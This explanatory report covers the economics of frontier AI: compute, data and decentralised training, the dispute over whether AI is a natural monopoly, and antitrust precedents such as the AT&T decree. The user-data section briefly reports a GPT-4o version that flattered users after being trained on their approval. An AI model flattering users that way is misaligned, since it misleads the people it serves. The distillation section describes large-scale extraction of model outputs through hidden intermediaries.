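Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, compares AI data centres with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. American telecommunications companies raised their investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, and many then failed, but the later internet ran on some of the cables they left behind. AI chips are unlikely to stay useful in the same way. The site, building and grid connection will last much longer, so they are the parts of a data centre most like land. A law could transfer them to new owners, who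 would then have to pay for new chips every few years.

### Whether the supply can grow

The supply of farmland is nearly fixed, so land reformers mostly had to take it from someone, but the supply of chips can grow fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the amount of compute shipped in the Google chips that Broadcom helps make doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Over several years, a government could therefore create new holders of compute by paying for extra capacity, without taking any from existing owners.

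Chip supply is much less flexible in the short run, because every chip designer depends on the same few suppliers. The clearest case is memory, which accounted for 63% of the component cost of AI chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, up from 52% in early 2024. The three companies that make the fast memory for AI chips have a concentration index of 4,174, according to Akimitsu. When their factories are full, a public buyer can get more memory only by displacing another customer.

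Akimitsu adds that the price of an input far up the supply chain barely affects the cost of the finished product, because the input is such a small part of that cost. The larger danger is losing the input altogether. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, but gallium occurs in aluminium ores around the world. Industrial policy can therefore reduce this concentration by getting more refineries built in other countries.

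Electricity is scarce in particular places, even in countries with enough power overall, because the local grid can't always deliver it. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, Marciniak reports, and the Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand. In West London, where data centres helped fill the available grid capacity, some housing developers were told in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Capacity had gone to whoever applied first. Under a rule like that, companies that already have a connection hold an advantage that a newcomer can't quickly buy, however many chips it has.

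### Training across scattered machines

A gigawatt data centre consists of thousands of racks, and a law could easily assign each rack to a different owner. Getting separately owned machines to train one model together is harder. If they could do it well, ownership could be spread widely without splitting up the training run. According to Epoch AI, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest sites each held less than 2% of that total.

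Communication is the main obstacle. In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text, and all the groups exchange corrections after every step. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years, with each exchange taking about eight days.

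DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic. Every site starts with the same model and trains alone for many steps on its own text. It then sends the others the total change in its parameters, all the sites apply the average change, and the next round begins. The researchers found that sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

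Compression reduces communication further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained for 30 steps before communicating. It then sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 parameter changes, and saved most of the rest to add to the next round. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits. Sending the whole block at the usual 32 bits per value would have taken 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. With only one communication every 30 steps, each participant sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

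The result was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. That is an achievement for strangers working over the internet, but Meta had released LLaMA-2 in 2023. By the 6ND rule (six operations per parameter per token), training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about a thousand times as many, and newer frontier models have probably used more.

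Anyone could join the Covenant run without permission, but each participant was expected to bring a server with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round.

Parameter counts alone can exaggerate what such projects have achieved. In 2025 DiLoCoX, a related method, was tested on a model with 107 billion parameters. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, pointed out that the amount of training text was not disclosed, so the model may have had very little training. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for the standard method.

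Home computers can help train a model if each one holds only a piece of it. Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages. Each machine stored one stage and passed compressed results to the next. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100 chips in a data centre. It took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, a twenty-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

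Avraham and colleagues hope that this method will lead to collectively owned models, because no contributor ever holds all the parameters, so none can take the whole model. But Pluralis chose the model and the training text, and ran the services that admitted participants, saved checkpoints and monitored the run. The contributors supplied the machines and had little say in what they trained.

Since 2020, the largest decentralised runs have grown about twentyfold a year, four times as fast as frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but it doubts that they will do so this decade. Folding@home, a protein simulation network and the largest volunteer computing project in history, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, a twenty-fifth of the total used to train Grok 4. DiLoCo also becomes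 less efficient as sites join. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and a rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites implies that a run would need six times as much compute for the same result.

The companies that already own the most chips can use these methods too. Douillard reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that a company could split a frontier run among sites in different grid regions when no single place has enough power. At least for now, a hyperscaler with dozens of sites and fast private links between them has more to gain from this than a group of volunteers.

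### Why data can be shared without dividing it

Chip time used by one firm isn't available to another, just as two families can't each harvest the whole of one field. Economists call such goods rival. Data is non-rival, since copying a file leaves the original intact. If a company gave ten competitors a copy of its trillion-token data set, all eleven would have the full set, and the company would lose only the advantage of being the sole holder.

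Dividing data the way Japan divided estates is therefore a poor idea. In the 2022 formula, a firm with a tenth of the tokens has a data penalty about 1.9 times (10^0.28) as large. A firm with a full copy avoids that increase, although it still needs enough compute to train on all the data.

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that society gains when many firms use the same data, but that a firm may hoard its data for fear that a rival will use it to take over the market. In their model, an economy in which consumers own their data and can sell it to several firms comes close to the best outcome. This is one of the economists' proposals closest to what the distributists wanted, although each person's data would be worth very little.

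Most of the value of data comes from combining it. A researcher can learn almost nothing about whether a drug works from one patient's record, but may learn a great deal from 100,000 records, and more if they can link prescriptions to later hospital visits. Nobody can train a useful model on one person's messages, so small owners of data would need some organisation to pool it for them, whereas a family can live off three hectares of land.

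More of the same data brings diminishing returns. Under the fitted formula, doubling the number of tokens reduces the data penalty by only about 18%. A hospital's second 100,000 records of the same kind will usually add less than its first 100,000.

Although data is easy to copy, its holder can often prevent copying, most simply by keeping the data on private servers. Trade secret law penalises theft, contracts restrict what customers may do with the data they receive, and copyright protects text and images, though not the facts in them. The European Union also has a special right for databases. Privacy law can forbid a transfer the holder wants to make. Even widely available text can be expensive to use. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

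Secrecy has limits, because a competitor can use a model's answers as training data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

### Public text, conversations and practice environments

Public text is the easiest kind of training data to obtain. Pluralis and the Covenant team both trained mainly on collections of web text that anyone can download. Their models fell short of the frontier for other reasons, mainly a lack of compute. But the supply of good human writing grows slowly, and the largest developers can pay for books and archives that the free collections leave out.

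User interaction data includes the questions, corrections and ratings of people using a product, and usually only the company that runs the product has the full record. Goldstein and Salib argue that the value of this data diminishes and probably turns negative beyond some point. Their example is a 2025 version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively after OpenAI gave too much weight to their approval. This shows the danger of training on ratings, but it is weaker evidence about other records, such as a programmer's corrections to faulty code. Whether user interaction data helps a leading company stay ahead is still disputed.

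A practice environment is a virtual setting for reinforcement learning, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and a program that tests the repair. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now depends mainly on how many good environments a company's engineers can build. Unlike user conversations, environments don't require existing customers, so a new firm with the money and skill can build or buy them. But Goldstein and Salib concede that training for physical work, such as an electrician's, may require data from people doing the job.

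An environment is software, so copying it costs almost nothing, but a company can keep it secret more easily than text it took from the web. It also stops being useful once a model solves every task in it, because all the attempts then receive the same score and there is nothing left to reinforce. Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts like this during INTELLECT-2. A law that gave competitors a single copy of a company's environments would help them for a while, but the company would keep building harder ones.

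### The inputs compared

The table separates compute for training from compute for inference, because they divide so differently.

| Input | Can owners divide it? | Effect of scale | Useful life | Can supply grow? | Does one use exclude another? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Yes, into working farms | Small farms can match large ones where labour is plentiful | Indefinite with care | Barely | Yes | Labour, water, seed |
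| Workshop machines | Yes, one machine can support a firm | Modest where firms share the work | Years to decades | Yes | Yes | Skill, credit, customers |
| Compute for training | The chips, yes; a single run, only at a cost | A tenth of the compute gives about 1.4 times the reducible loss in pretraining | About 3 to 7 years | Fast, but through a few suppliers | Yes | Memory, electricity, data, expertise |
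| Compute for inference | Mostly | Larger operators keep chips busier | About 3 to 7 years, sometimes longer for small models | Fast, but through a few suppliers | Yes | A trained model, memory, electricity |
| Public text | Better copied whole | Diminishing returns | Long, though facts go out of date | Slowly | No, but copyright can restrict it | Compute, filtering |
| User interaction data | Better copied whole | Worth little until pooled, then diminishing returns | Varies as products and habits change | With the number of users | No, but secrecy and privacy law restrict it | A product people use, compute |
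| Practice environments | Better copied whole | Diminishing returns as models master the tasks | Until models solve them | Yes, with money and engineers | No, but secrecy restricts it | Engineers, compute |

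## Whether frontier AI tends towards monopoly

A law to spread control of AI is easier to justify if control would otherwise stay concentrated. If competitors can match the leading developers within months, the problem may disappear before a five-year lawsuit ends. But if the costs of AI favour a single supplier, breaking up a dominant firm may only let another take its place. Economists and legal scholars disagree about which case is closer to the truth, and much of their argument is about natural monopoly.

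### The cost test

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than any two or more firms could. The formal condition is that costs are subadditive, meaning that

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of dividing the quantity Q into two parts, Q1 and Q2. C stands for the cost of producing a given quantity.

High fixed costs and low marginal costs (the cost of one more unit) can make it cheaper for one firm to serve a market than for two. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and answering a million questions with it costs $1,000. One firm can train a model and answer a trillion questions a year for $2 billion. If two firms each train a model and answer half the questions, each spends $1.5 billion. The total is then $3 billion, 50% more for the same answers.

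The two firms would also struggle to stay in business. If their models are interchangeable, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other. They keep undercutting each other until the price falls to $1,000 per million questions, and neither earns back its $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Eventually one firm gives up or the two merge, and the survivor can raise its price.

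In a market of 20 trillion questions, one firm would spend $21 billion and two would spend $22 billion. The market still passes the formal test, since training one model is cheaper than training two. But the second firm now adds only about 5% to the total cost, and customers might gladly pay that for a choice of models. So the size of the fixed cost relative to the whole market matters more than whether one firm can serve it for less than two.

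### The argument for a tendency to monopoly

Tejas Narechania, an American law professor, applied this test to machine learning in a 2022 article. Training a model takes far more computing than producing an answer, so the average cost of an answer falls as more people use the model. Narechania also described a feedback loop, in which the first product on the market collects data from its users before any competitor has users. The data improves the model, which attracts more users and turns a small lead into a large one.

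Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extend the diagnosis to the whole supply chain. They divide it into hardware, cloud, models and applications, and worry most about vertical integration, where one company operates at several of these layers. A cloud company with its own model can favour that model when chips are scarce, or sell the two only as a bundle. They doubt that open models solve this, because anyone who runs one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. They also argue that waiting to act is risky, because it gives the largest companies time to build political influence as well as market share.

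In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Korinek and Vipra found strong economies of scale but also fierce competition. An earlier version, which Brookings published in 2023, also described economies of scope, meaning that one company can build several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. Their main fear is "tipping", in which a market suddenly goes from many early competitors to one or two, as happened with online platforms in the 2000s. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, although the AI market is also growing.

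Their paper also shows how quickly a diagnosis can go out of date. The 2023 draft described a market that OpenAI's GPT-4 dominated. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and users comparing answers from the top two models preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which Korinek and Vipra considered close to Bertrand competition. Prices that low fit both sides of the dispute, since they can reflect healthy rivalry or come before most of the rivals go out of business.

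*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, was published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute. It draws up general criteria for natural monopoly, adapts them to the way companies build AI models, and applies them to the market for pretrained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Goldstein and Salib object that this whole group of studies came before two important changes, the shift to reinforcement learning and the arrival of cheap, capable open models from China's DeepSeek.

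### Fixed costs in a large market

Goldstein and Salib begin their reply by comparing fixed costs with the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, that running OpenAI's models for users cost around $5 billion, and that the company's revenue in 2025 was more than $13 billion. On those figures, splitting OpenAI's business between two firms would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or about 17%.

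This understates the fixed cost, because final training runs took less than a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. If all $5 billion counts as fixed, having two firms instead of one would raise the total cost from $10 billion to $15 billion, or by 50%. But revenue has grown since then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. A market that large can pay for several research programmes of the 2024 size, though research budgets have grown too.

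Goldstein and Salib also compare AI to a ping-pong ball factory. Once the first factory is running at full capacity, a rival may be able to build the second as cheaply as the first owner could. The comparison fits data centres better than models, because a developer can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can get, and supply is limited by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grows three- to fourfold. In such a shortage, no single company can serve everyone, and a rival with its own chips will find customers.

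### The arithmetic of fast following

Fast following means matching the leading model some months later at a fraction of its cost. Goldstein and Salib argue that it should continue because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, and because performance rises slowly with compute, so a follower with a much smaller budget ends up only slightly behind. Their main example is GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million.

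If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of k each year, a developer that waits t years pays 1/k^t of the original cost. If the cost falls tenfold each year and the developer waits six months, it pays 1/√10 of the original cost, or about a third. The table shows how much this fraction depends on the rate.

| Annual fall in training cost | Basis | Cost after 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
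|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of MIRI's range | 79% | 71% | 50% |
| 2.8-fold | Compute needed halves every 8 months | 71% | 59% | 35% |
| 10-fold | Illustration | 46% | 32% | 10% |
| 20-fold | MIRI's central estimate | 37% | 22% | 5% |
| 200-fold | High end of MIRI's range | 17% | 7% | 0.5% |

The slower rates have more support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that better methods halve the compute needed every six to eight months. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, this makes training about 4.5 times cheaper each year, so waiting six months would cut the cost roughly in half.

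The faster rates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each level of ability fell. The rate is 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. The 20-fold rate in the table is the post's forecast for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold. That range is so wide that catching up with the frontier could be very cheap or still quite expensive.

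The tenfold figure is better known as a rate of decline in prices than in training costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a slower decline found by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens over three years, or about 3.7-fold a year. Falling prices help customers, but they don't directly show what it costs a new firm to train a competing model.

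Following also gets more expensive over time. Suppose that the leader's training run costs $500 million today and that the cost of leading runs keeps growing tenfold every three years, roughly its pace since GPT-4. Six months ago the leader's run would have cost about $340 million. With the cost of matching a given run falling tenfold a year, a follower could match it today for about $110 million. In three years the leader's run would cost $5 billion and the follower's $1.1 billion. The follower would still pay about a fifth of what the leader pays, but far fewer companies can raise $1.1 billion than $110 million. Fast following keeps any one model's lead short, but it doesn't guarantee that there will always be many followers.

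### Whether popularity makes a model better

The feedback loop from user data would be a more lasting advantage than the cost of training, because money alone can't buy another company's users. Goldstein and Salib contrast AI with social media, where each new Facebook user gives everyone else another person to connect with, and doubling the users roughly quadruples the possible connections. A person asking Claude for help with a spreadsheet gains nothing directly from other people using it. Other users matter only if their data improves the model, but reinforcement learning relies more on problems that a program can check than on records of conversations.

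The history of the industry supports them. Google had vast amounts of user data in 2017, and its researchers had just invented the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI then had the most popular chatbot but still lost its technical lead. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model ability for about a year, but after February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times in less than two and a half years, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks.

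User data could become more important as companies train AI agents on long office tasks. A program can't easily check the results of these tasks, so customers' corrections may be the best guide. A popular product also has advantages unrelated to data, because people get used to it and companies build their software around it.

Differences between models make a monopoly less likely. If one model is better at mathematics and another at writing code, many customers will pay for both, even if one is cheaper or better on average.

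### Does market power pay for research?

Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power may be useful even if it raises prices for a while. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their theory of growth through "creative destruction". In this theory, companies pay for research because a better product will earn them high profits until someone else improves on it.

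Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion to develop a model and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until rivals catch up. A six-month lead would bring in $3 billion, enough to make the research worthwhile. If the laboratory expected only a three-month lead, which would bring in $1.5 billion, it would not start. A permanent lead would be the most profitable, but a company with no rivals has less reason to replace a product that already makes money.

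Goldstein and Salib conclude that today's market, with about four companies at the frontier and cheaper followers close behind, may be near the best arrangement. They would leave it alone for now, even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They particularly oppose treating AI like a public utility, with a regulator setting prices and quality, because nobody can predict which research will succeed.

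Aghion and Howitt's original 1992 model supports only part of this, since in it more market power brings more research. The idea that innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition comes from a 2005 study by Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues, who found that innovation by British firms first rose and then fell as competition increased. Nobody has made a similar measurement to show which side of the peak the AI industry is on.

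The argument also covers only research by the companies that build models. Narechania and Sitaraman are more concerned about companies that build products on those models. A start-up that makes legal software may not invest if it expects its model supplier to copy the product or favour a rival version. They think rules that open access to models would increase this kind of innovation. Such a rule may help the start-up while also reducing what the model developer can earn from its research.

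### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models provide the best test of whether followers can catch up quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, counting from the day Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the score that Kimi later matched. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

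Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer lags:

- Epoch AI's four-month average for 2026 is up from three months in an earlier measurement.
- Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but it used another organisation's test results.
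- On cyber security, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found no improvement on that by October.
- On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, the lag was about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

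These results agree with Goldstein and Salib, who expected followers to trail by about six months. The results don't show clearly whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's index suggests it has widened slightly, while in Mozilla's figures open models are improving faster than closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues warn against tracking the gap with one set of benchmarks over several years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period.

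A few months' lead still seems to be worth a lot of money. China's six leading AI companies, most of which give their best models away, together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On OpenRouter, closed models accounted for 96% of revenue between May and September 2025, although eight of the ten most used models there were open by August 2026. Open models could still be putting pressure on the leaders, because strong competition would also produce low revenue. Companies that sell access to the same free model can't charge much more than it costs to run.

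Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader on one index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Most users of the strongest open models therefore still have to rent machines, as Narechania and Sitaraman predicted.

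### Followers that learn from the leader

Some of the followers' speed comes from distillation, training one model on another's answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hide the customer's identity. It alleges that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

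The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Goldstein and Salib rely on the same figure. But the advisory is a poor guide to the original V3, released in December 2024. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although neither was on sale until later that year. The original V3 could have drawn only on older models such as GPT-4o. A simpler objection is that the $5.6 million covers one training run and none of the research before it. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published cost also leaves out research, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's work without paying for that research again.

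Distillation has spread widely in Chinese industry, but it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique.

American developers have agreed to work together to stop distillation, in which followers train their own models on the answers of leading ones. Security agencies advise the developers to share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. These defences are incomplete because a follower can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points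 out. The American government has also threatened sanctions. If these measures worked, the leaders would keep their advantage for longer and followers would need more compute of their own. The market for models could therefore become more concentrated, even if the government had good security reasons for acting.

### Private models and automated research

All these lags are between open models and closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lag of three months is actually six. Followers also can't distil a model that only the company can use.

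Private models matter more if they speed up research. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online digest of the economists' paper, describes their "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with better internal models makes faster progress on the next one. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and its private models speed up its research by 50%, while the public models a follower has to use add only 25%. Over the next year, the leader makes progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace and the follower makes 15 months' worth, so the gap grows from four months' worth of work to seven. The gap would keep growing as long as the leader's models stayed that much better.

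This is a stronger argument for eventual monopoly than the original one about user data, because reinforcement learning does not weaken it. But it depends on the leader keeping its best tools to itself. Withholding its newest model from sale would keep it from people who work for rivals, but would also give up revenue the company may need for the next training run. Several leading laboratories could also speed up together, leaving the followers behind without giving any one company a monopoly.

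### The layers that Goldstein and Salib leave out

Goldstein and Salib's argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* is narrower than the title, covering only the market for general-purpose models and not chips, chipmaking machines or cloud computing. They accept that this excludes arguments about vertical integration, and that chips and cloud look substantially more concentrated than models. Akimitsu's concentration indexes show the same pattern.

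They reply that vertical integration sometimes adds a competitor. Google, for example, gave Nvidia a serious rival by designing its own AI chips. But those chips also strengthened Google as a supplier to other model developers, including Anthropic.

Strong competition between model developers could increase their suppliers' profits. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1%, or $100 billion, because competition holds prices close to the cost of electricity and computing. Most of the remaining $9.9 trillion per company would go to the suppliers of those inputs. If the suppliers also face competition, the public benefits from low prices. But, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, a company that controls a scarce chip can keep much of the money.

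### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be how far followers lag behind the best models, including unreleased ones, measured over several years. A lag that stayed at around six months would support Goldstein and Salib. If the lag grew to a year or more and the same laboratory stayed in the lead, the most likely explanation would be the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe. Outsiders can't measure this lag now because companies don't have to report what their unreleased models can do.

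Tighter controls on distillation would be another test. If Chinese developers kept pace without access to American models' answers, fast following would look like a lasting feature of the technology. If they fell behind, fast following would turn out to depend on how freely the leaders sell access.

If followers limit the leaders' market power, a closed model's price should fall towards the cost of running it when an open model matches it. Market power also depends on whether new companies can enter. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place in Korinek and Vipra's ranking within 17 months of its founding, at great expense. If no new company manages this in the next few years, the rising cost of following may have closed the market to newcomers, even though the existing companies still compete.

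None of these tests covers vertical integration. Assessing it would require knowing whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer independent developers the same chips, at the same time and on the same terms, as their own laboratories. The contracts are mostly confidential, and competition authorities are among the few bodies that can demand to see them.

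## Antitrust action on mergers, partnerships and exclusionary conduct

Competition authorities can demand to see the contracts between cloud companies and AI laboratories, but they need a legal ground to change them. Antitrust law has two main branches. Merger control applies when one business gains control of another, and authorities usually review the deal before it closes. The law on monopolisation, which Europeans call abuse of dominance, applies when an already powerful firm shuts out its rivals. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice enforce both.

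### Merger control

The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to buy another's shares or assets if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. Since 1976 the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act has made companies notify the agencies of most large deals before completing them. The threshold is $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector*. The companies then usually wait 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more documents. To stop the deal, an agency has to sue. The FTC used to bring some of these cases before its own administrative judges, but it now takes them only to federal courts, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

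Officials need a theory of harm, an explanation of how the deal would hurt customers or competitors. Under the agencies' 2023 guidelines, they presume that a merger between competitors is harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. A merger between a supplier and its customer doesn't change the index, because the two companies sell different things. The usual worry there is foreclosure, or shutting rivals out of a market by denying, degrading or overpricing something they need.

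Foreclosure isn't always profitable. Suppose a cloud company earns $200 million a year from renting chips to an independent AI developer. If it cuts the developer off, some of the developer's customers switch to the cloud company's own model, which brings in an extra $300 million a year in profit. The cloud company gains $100 million a year. If it owned only a quarter of the model business, it would collect $75 million of the extra profit and lose $125 million overall. If the developer could easily rent chips from someone else, cutting it off wouldn't drive its customers to the cloud company's model.

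The agencies can try to block a deal, or they can allow it if the companies sell part of the business or make a promise about future conduct. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British company that licenses its processor designs to most of the chip industry. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm's technology to hold back competitors that relied on it, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

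### Monopolisation

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market. A plaintiff first has to define the market, usually by asking what customers would buy instead if the price rose by about 5%. The definition could matter a great deal in a case against Nvidia, whose share is 92% by one count but 62.5% by Epoch AI's broader count.

The plaintiff must then prove that the firm has monopoly power in that market. In a 1945 ruling against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a share of over 90% was enough and that 60 or 64% was doubtful. Modern courts also ask whether new competitors could enter, but Nvidia would still have a much stronger defence under the market definition that gives it a 62.5% share.

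Monopoly power alone is legal in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1966 that the offence of monopolization does not cover growth from a better product, business skill or historical accident, and added in 2004 that charging monopoly prices is lawful by itself. If Nvidia reached its 92% market share by designing better chips, no court can break it up for that share alone. Antitrust law covers particular deals and conduct, so it does not apply to a concentrated market where no company has done anything wrong.

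The plaintiff therefore also has to show an exclusionary act. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes this as conduct that can create or prolong monopoly power by impairing rivals' opportunities, and that either brings consumers no benefit, isn't needed for the benefit it brings, or does disproportionate harm. The paper's three main examples are refusing to deal with a rival (which American courts rarely punish), requiring customers or suppliers to deal only with one firm, and tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. If the plaintiff wins, the court can forbid the conduct, order the firm to share something or, in rare cases, break up the firm.

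European law also allows a firm to be dominant, but it places more duties on dominant firms. It can treat very high prices as an abuse and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Another part of the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors. AI companies have asked for an exemption so they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

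### The 1956 AT&T decree

The best evidence that antitrust enforcement can spread control of a technology comes from the American telephone monopoly. In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, whose local telephone companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, and the government wanted to separate it from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

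The Defense Department relied on AT&T's research subsidiary, Bell Labs, and lobbied against breaking up AT&T. In January 1956 the government and AT&T settled through a consent decree, a court order on agreed terms. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free to almost anyone, license later ones at reasonable rates, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. It had previously charged licensees 1 to 6% of their net sales. The free patents made up 1.3% of all American patents in force, and more than half covered technology outside telecommunications.

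*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. It compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had received equally many citations before 1949. The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. Over the next five years, other companies cited Bell's patents 17% more than expected from the comparison group, an increase of about 1,000 citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Citations from them rose by 32%, against about 6% from large, old companies.

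The suit concerned telephone equipment, but Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in that field. AT&T's local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor that could use the patents for free still had few customers. The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. AT&T's shares rose about 11% relative to the market in early 1954, as a settlement became likely, which suggests that investors valued keeping the company together far more than the patents.

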